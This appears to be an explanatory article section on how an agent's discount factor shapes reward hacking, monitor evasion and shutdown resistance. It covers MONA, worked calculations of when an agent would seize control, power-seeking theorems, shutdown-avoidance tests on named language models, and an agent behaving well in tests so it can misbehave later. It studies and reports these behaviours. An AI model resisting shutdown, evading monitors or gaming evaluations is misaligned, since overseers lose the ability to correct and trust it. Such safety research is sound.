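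Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA mainly for systems whose strategies people can't evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could probably still detect and correct. But they suggested using it sooner where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable, because training an agent against an imperfect monitor can teach it to evade the monitor.

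### When approval brings the future back

Setting γ to 0 does not by itself prevent an agent from learning a long-term hack. If the overseer's approval equals an ordinary agent's discount factor times the actual value of the next state, then the immediate reward plus approval equals the ordinary agent's Bellman target, and the agent learns the same policy, including any hacks. MONA's protection depends on the overseer judging each step without using the step's actual consequences.

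Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this in the loan setting. They had a second model, kept fixed during training, decide from each summary, and used the result as the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this led the second model to decisions that scored well. The agent was trained to look only one step ahead, but the approval for that step depended on the outcome.

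The safest kind of approval the paper describes asks whether a step would help the overseer finish the task themselves. This excludes useful steps that the overseer could recognize but not continue from. The paper's main experiments instead ask whether the step looks useful for the agent, which allows more steps. A prediction market could forecast better, but traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and drive up the approval without mentioning the problem.

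MONA also can't prevent a hack that fits within one step. In the programming setting, a model could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. If a step is a whole answer, the model may have thousands of tokens in which to prepare and carry out a hack. A designer who relies on MONA has to make steps short enough for the overseer to judge, which is harder if the agent can do serious damage in a single action.

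### What a trained model may still pursue

A model trained with γ = 0 may still make long-term plans, because the discount factor describes only what training rewards. Developers first train language models to predict the next token, yet the models learn to write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's objection that a model could learn to plan ahead internally even under myopic training. They accept that MONA removes only the incentive from reinforcement learning, and that a model may pursue a hack because of a character it acquired another way.

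In one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model received more reward for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid it. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and that this shaped what it tried during training. Because earlier habits can persist in this way, a developer can't infer a trained model's aims from γ and has to test its behaviour, for example by changing one detail in otherwise identical applications.

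Delayed harm is a separate problem, because an agent can cause it without planning ahead. Suppose an agent frees up disk space by deleting old backups. It receives a reward of 1 immediately, and the company loses 50 a month later when it needs the files. With γ = 0, the agent deletes the backups unless the overseer foresees the problem and gives the action an approval below −1. An agent with a long horizon could learn from experience to keep the backups, but only if its training episodes last at least a month and the reward includes the loss.

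MONA is the better choice if the overseer can foresee such harms more reliably than the reward can measure them. If the reward measures the harms accurately but the overseer often misses them, a short horizon removes the agent's only way of learning to avoid them.

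## Patience, power and shutdown

An agent trained with γ = 0 has no incentive to give up reward now to keep running later. With a higher γ, the rewards it would lose at shutdown count too, so it has a reason to stop its operators from switching it off.

### What an agent would pay to stay on

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step, and its operators will switch it off after the current step unless it accepts an immediate penalty to prevent this. The later rewards are worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1−γ), so the agent would accept a penalty of up to 19 at γ = 0.95 and up to 99 at γ = 0.99.

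The calculation assumes that reward stops at shutdown, that the agent can affect the switch and that it maximizes this return. If it can't affect the switch, its patience makes no difference. If it has only ten more steps to run, with a reward of 1 at each, it would give up at most 10 to stay on, whatever its γ. If every step instead brings a loss of 1, an agent with γ = 0.99 would accept a further loss of up to 99 to make its operators switch it off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a similar agent, which gets zero reward at shutdown and negative rewards everywhere else, and shuts down immediately if it can.

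Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, extends the calculation to cases where shutdown is only a risk. In his model, the operators switch the agent off with probability p at each step. The agent can instead seize control, which costs it C and the present step's reward but removes the risk for good. This is worthwhile if C is less than

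γ/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−p))

The second term is the value of continuing under the risk, with the hazard rate incorporated into γ. At γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, the two terms are 99 and 50.25, so the agent would give up to 48.75 in reward to avoid the risk.

If C is zero, the switching value simplifies to 1/(1+√p), or about 0.91 for p = 1%. An effective horizon of 11 steps is then enough to make seizing control worthwhile, although the operators would take 100 steps on average to switch the agent off.

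Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, the agent would also need a high enough chance of success. The table shows both thresholds for p = 1%.

| γ | Highest cost worth paying if success is certain | Lowest chance of success worth trying if C is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | not worthwhile even if C is zero | not worthwhile even if success is certain |
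| 0.95 | 2.2 | 88% |
| 0.99 | 48.75 | 51% |
| 0.999 | 908 | 9% |

A more patient agent would therefore accept worse odds as well as higher costs.

Saklakov also claims that an agent with no built-in concern for people would avoid shutdown under almost any reward function, but the theorem he relies on proves a weaker claim.

### Keeping options open

In these examples, the reward after shutdown is zero by assumption. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead let the shutdown state have any reward, like every other state. They ask whether avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

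A small graph of states shows how the answer depends on γ. The agent has two branches to choose from:

start → shutdown, where it stays forever

start → corridor → room A or room B, where it stays forever

Suppose we draw a random reward between 0 and 1 for the shutdown state, the corridor and each room. At γ = 0, the agent compares only shutdown with the corridor. Each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the agent avoids shutdown half the time. As γ approaches 1, the corridor's reward stops mattering, and the agent compares shutdown with the better of the two rooms. Shutdown and the two rooms are equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent avoids shutdown two thirds of the time. In between, the probability that it avoids shutdown is 1/2 + γ/6.

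With n rooms, the probability is (1−γ)/2 + γn/(n+1).

| γ | 2 rooms | 10 rooms | 100 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 70% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 87% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 66.5% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| Approaching 1 | 66.7% | 90.9% | 99.0% |

The preference for avoiding shutdown appears as γ rises, and the number of rooms determines how strong it can become. The agent usually avoids shutdown because it is only one of many places where the agent could end up, not because shutdown is special.

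Turner and colleagues prove their results by swapping rewards between states. If one branch contains an exact copy of another, a swap turns any reward function that favours the smaller branch into one that favours the larger. At least as many rearrangements of the rewards therefore favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. This holds at every γ, but few environments contain exact copies. In the graph above, for example, the shutdown branch has nothing that matches the corridor.

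Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown doesn't require an exact copy, but it applies only to agents that maximize average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. For these agents, rewards collected on the way to a final state don't matter. In Pac-Man, for example, dying immediately leads to one final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach, so most reward functions favour staying alive. They conjecture that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

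They define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the best value an agent can achieve from there. They leave out the reward for the present state and rescale the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1. In the two-room graph, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the corridor has a power of 2/3. But the action that leads to more power isn't always optimal for more reward functions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3. The first is optimal for only a third of reward functions and the second for two thirds, because reaching the more powerful state can be a detour.

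### From optimal policies to trained agents

These theorems concern optimal policies in finite problems, and a trained agent's policy is rarely optimal. Counting reward functions is also a problem, because they aren't chosen at random in training. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this objection with the example of a person who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have become one.

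Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 100 rooms and the other branch still had two, an agent with γ close to 1 would enter Dreamland under about 98% of reward functions. He argues that if agents behaved this way, designers could easily make them harmless. If a capable agent would instead recognize that Dreamland's rooms are all much like being switched off, he argues, counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do.

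Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar later proved a theorem about trained agents. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the right behaviour in the situations it met in training. In a new situation, they swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, and show that shutdown is then no longer optimal if γ is high enough. For example, suppose after the swap shutdown gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the other state gives 1 per step but is ten unrewarded steps further away. The agent avoids shutdown if γ¹⁰ is above 0.5, so γ must be above about 0.93.

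*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained models apply what they have learned to similar situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training included no albino snakes. This is a good reason to doubt the theorem's probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will generalize correctly to shutdown.

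Thorstad also reviews tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models released in 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, telling three models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance.

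The models had been told to finish a task, and these results depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. The tests are therefore better evidence of how models handle conflicting instructions than of how much they value distant rewards.

### Thornley's trade-off

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) argues that patience makes an agent harder to keep under control. His argument doesn't assume random rewards or a particular γ. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence whether the button is pressed.

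In Thornley's example, an agent's goal is to discover facts. A useful agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at the next step to discovering 50 now. Suppose it is also indifferent between running one more step without a discovery and shutting down immediately. It then prefers discovering nothing now and 101 facts at the next step to discovering 50 now and shutting down. It would therefore give up 50 facts to delay shutdown by one step.

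An agent with an ordinary discount factor makes this choice if 101γ > 50, which means γ must be above about 0.495, so an effective horizon of two steps is enough. At γ = 0.99, the agent would give up almost 100 facts for the same delay.

Thornley considers training impatient agents promising, but points out that impatience makes them less useful. An agent that always maximized only the next step's reward would be of little use for most tasks. Any more patient agent will sometimes give up immediate reward to influence the shutdown button, so its designers have to ensure that tampering always loses the agent more reward than it gains.

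A fixed penalty for tampering can fail if γ is too high. At a reward of 1 per step, a penalty of 1,000 is enough only if γ is below about 0.999. If the agent finds a way to earn 10 per step, the same penalty fails above γ ≈ 0.990. Thornley adds that the agent may not learn to avoid every kind of tampering. It could build a decoy button, for example, or persuade its operators not to press the real one.

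### Separating patience from resistance

Some proposals try to keep the agent patient without giving it a reason to resist shutdown. One makes obeying a shutdown instruction infinitely more important than the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) develops this idea with a kind of utility in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. Raising γ then can't make tampering worthwhile. But *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that this works only if the surrounding systems can cope when the agent shuts down. Switching off an agent that is controlling a power station, for example, may be dangerous.

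*The Law of Stop* also discusses a proposal by Vincent Conitzer to make shutdown the agent's main goal. Such an agent wouldn't resist its operators, but a patient one might go to great lengths to make them switch it off. Thornley's requirements rule this out as well.

A third approach is to make the agent neutral about how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grids where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The training rewarded them for choosing short and long runs equally often, and for collecting as many coins as possible in each. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly, so they could plan ahead within a run without having a reason to make it longer. They have no preference between runs of different lengths, so Thornley's conclusion, which assumes that an agent can rank any two outcomes, does not apply to them.

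Thorstad objects that neutrality can waste a lot of reward. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, a neutral agent collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. This loss is a problem when the designer wants a longer run. A neutral delivery robot might have no reason to recharge its battery if the designer treats running out of power as shutdown.

### Restricting agents that plan far ahead

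In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that the law should bar developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting.

They favor restricting development instead of relying on tests mainly because they think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 10 by misbehaving during a test, but the testers will then refuse to release it. If it behaves well, it is released and can earn 1,000 by misbehaving 100 steps later. At γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth about 366 to the agent, so it behaves well and passes the test. At γ = 0.95, that reward is worth only about 6, so the agent misbehaves during the test and is caught. The example assumes that the agent can predict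 how the testers will respond, which is more plausible for a highly capable agent.

Cohen and colleagues' category includes reinforcement learning agents that plan over long horizons, as well as agents built in other ways. A regulator couldn't tell from γ alone whether an agent belongs in this category. For example, a language model trained with γ = 1 on single answers may have a very short training horizon. The regulator would also need to know how long a step and an episode last and what the reward measures. Even then, the trained model might plan further ahead than its training required.

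*Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. It argues that limits based on computing power can miss agents that become more capable by using more computation after training. A limit on the number of actions is easier to check than a planning horizon. If the agent can't evade the limit and doesn't value what happens in later runs, the limit can also cap how much it would give up to stay on, as with the agent that had only ten steps to run.

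*The Law of Stop* recommends controls outside the agent, such as permissions that restrict what it can do before anyone needs to stop it. If these controls keep the switch out of the agent's reach, they remove one of the assumptions behind the figure of 99, so the agent can still have a long horizon. However, a capable agent may find a way around them.

Thorstad questions whether the case for strict policies is strong enough, because the theorems don't show that trained agents will seek power at people's expense. His objection weakens the claim that the danger is likely, but it doesn't address Cohen and colleagues' concern that tests might miss the danger if it exists.

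### The case for a patient agent

A ban on long horizons wouldn't remove every reason to resist shutdown. An agent with γ = 0.1 would give up at most 0.11 of immediate reward to keep earning 1 per step, but up to 111 to keep earning 1,000 per step. Even at γ = 0, an agent has a reason to disable its off switch if its operators would otherwise interrupt it before it received the current step's reward. Lowering γ protects against tampering only if the immediate gain from tampering is small.

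Impatience can also make an agent ignore a good reason to shut down. Thorstad argues that a shutdown request is evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares about the consequences may prefer to comply. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step and receives a request to shut down permanently. It believes continuing might cause harm equal to a loss of 10,000. The table shows how likely the harm must be before the agent prefers to shut down.

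| γ | Harm at the next step | Harm after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.2% | 32% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2.7% |

The impatient agent needs less evidence than the patient agent to shut down if the harm is immediate, because it gives up less future reward. But if the damage builds up slowly, as with a neglected bridge, and the harm would come 100 steps later, the impatient agent needs about twelve times as much certainty as the patient one.

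This argument for patience works only if the agent's reward includes the harm and the agent treats the shutdown request as evidence of that harm. If the reward leaves the harm out, a higher γ only makes the agent willing to give up more to stay on.
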